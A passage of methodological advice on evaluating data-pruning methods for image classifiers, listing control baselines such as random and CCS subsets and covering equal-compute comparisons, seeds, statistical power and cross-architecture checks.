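| Random subset with the same number of examples per class | Whether the method helps at all |
| Random subset with the method's example weights | Whether the gain comes from choosing or from weighting |
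| Subset chosen by gradient length | Whether direction adds anything |
| CCS applied to the same scores | Whether better coverage would do more |
| All the data, with the same total computation | Whether pruning is worthwhile for a single model |

The total computation should include scoring and any search for settings. Training runs on subsets should use the same number of updates and the same batch size. For online selection, Fan and colleagues recommend reporting results for equal numbers of tokens used in training and for equal numbers of tokens read. Measuring running time too shows whether a shortcut, such as scoring short extracts, saves time.

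Rerunning the baselines is safer than copying published figures. For AUM, a score based on how far the label's probability exceeds the next highest, Zhang and colleagues report 9.29% on CIFAR-100 at the 90% pruning rate, while Cho and colleagues report 45.00%. A gap that large suggests the two implementations keep opposite ends of the ranking.

One should choose settings on a validation set and use the test set only after the settings are final. Each seed needs its own scoring run, since repeating only the final training would hide the variation in the scores. Smaller differences take more seeds to detect. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, it would take about ten runs of each method to show that DUAL's 0.31-point lead over CCS on CIFAR-100 exceeds twice its standard error.

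Finally, the tests should include at least one network with a different architecture from the one that produced the scores, trained separately on the chosen data and on subsets picked by random selection and CCS. If the chosen data loses its advantage, the scores probably depended on the original network, and anyone using the subset for other models would need to score the data again.
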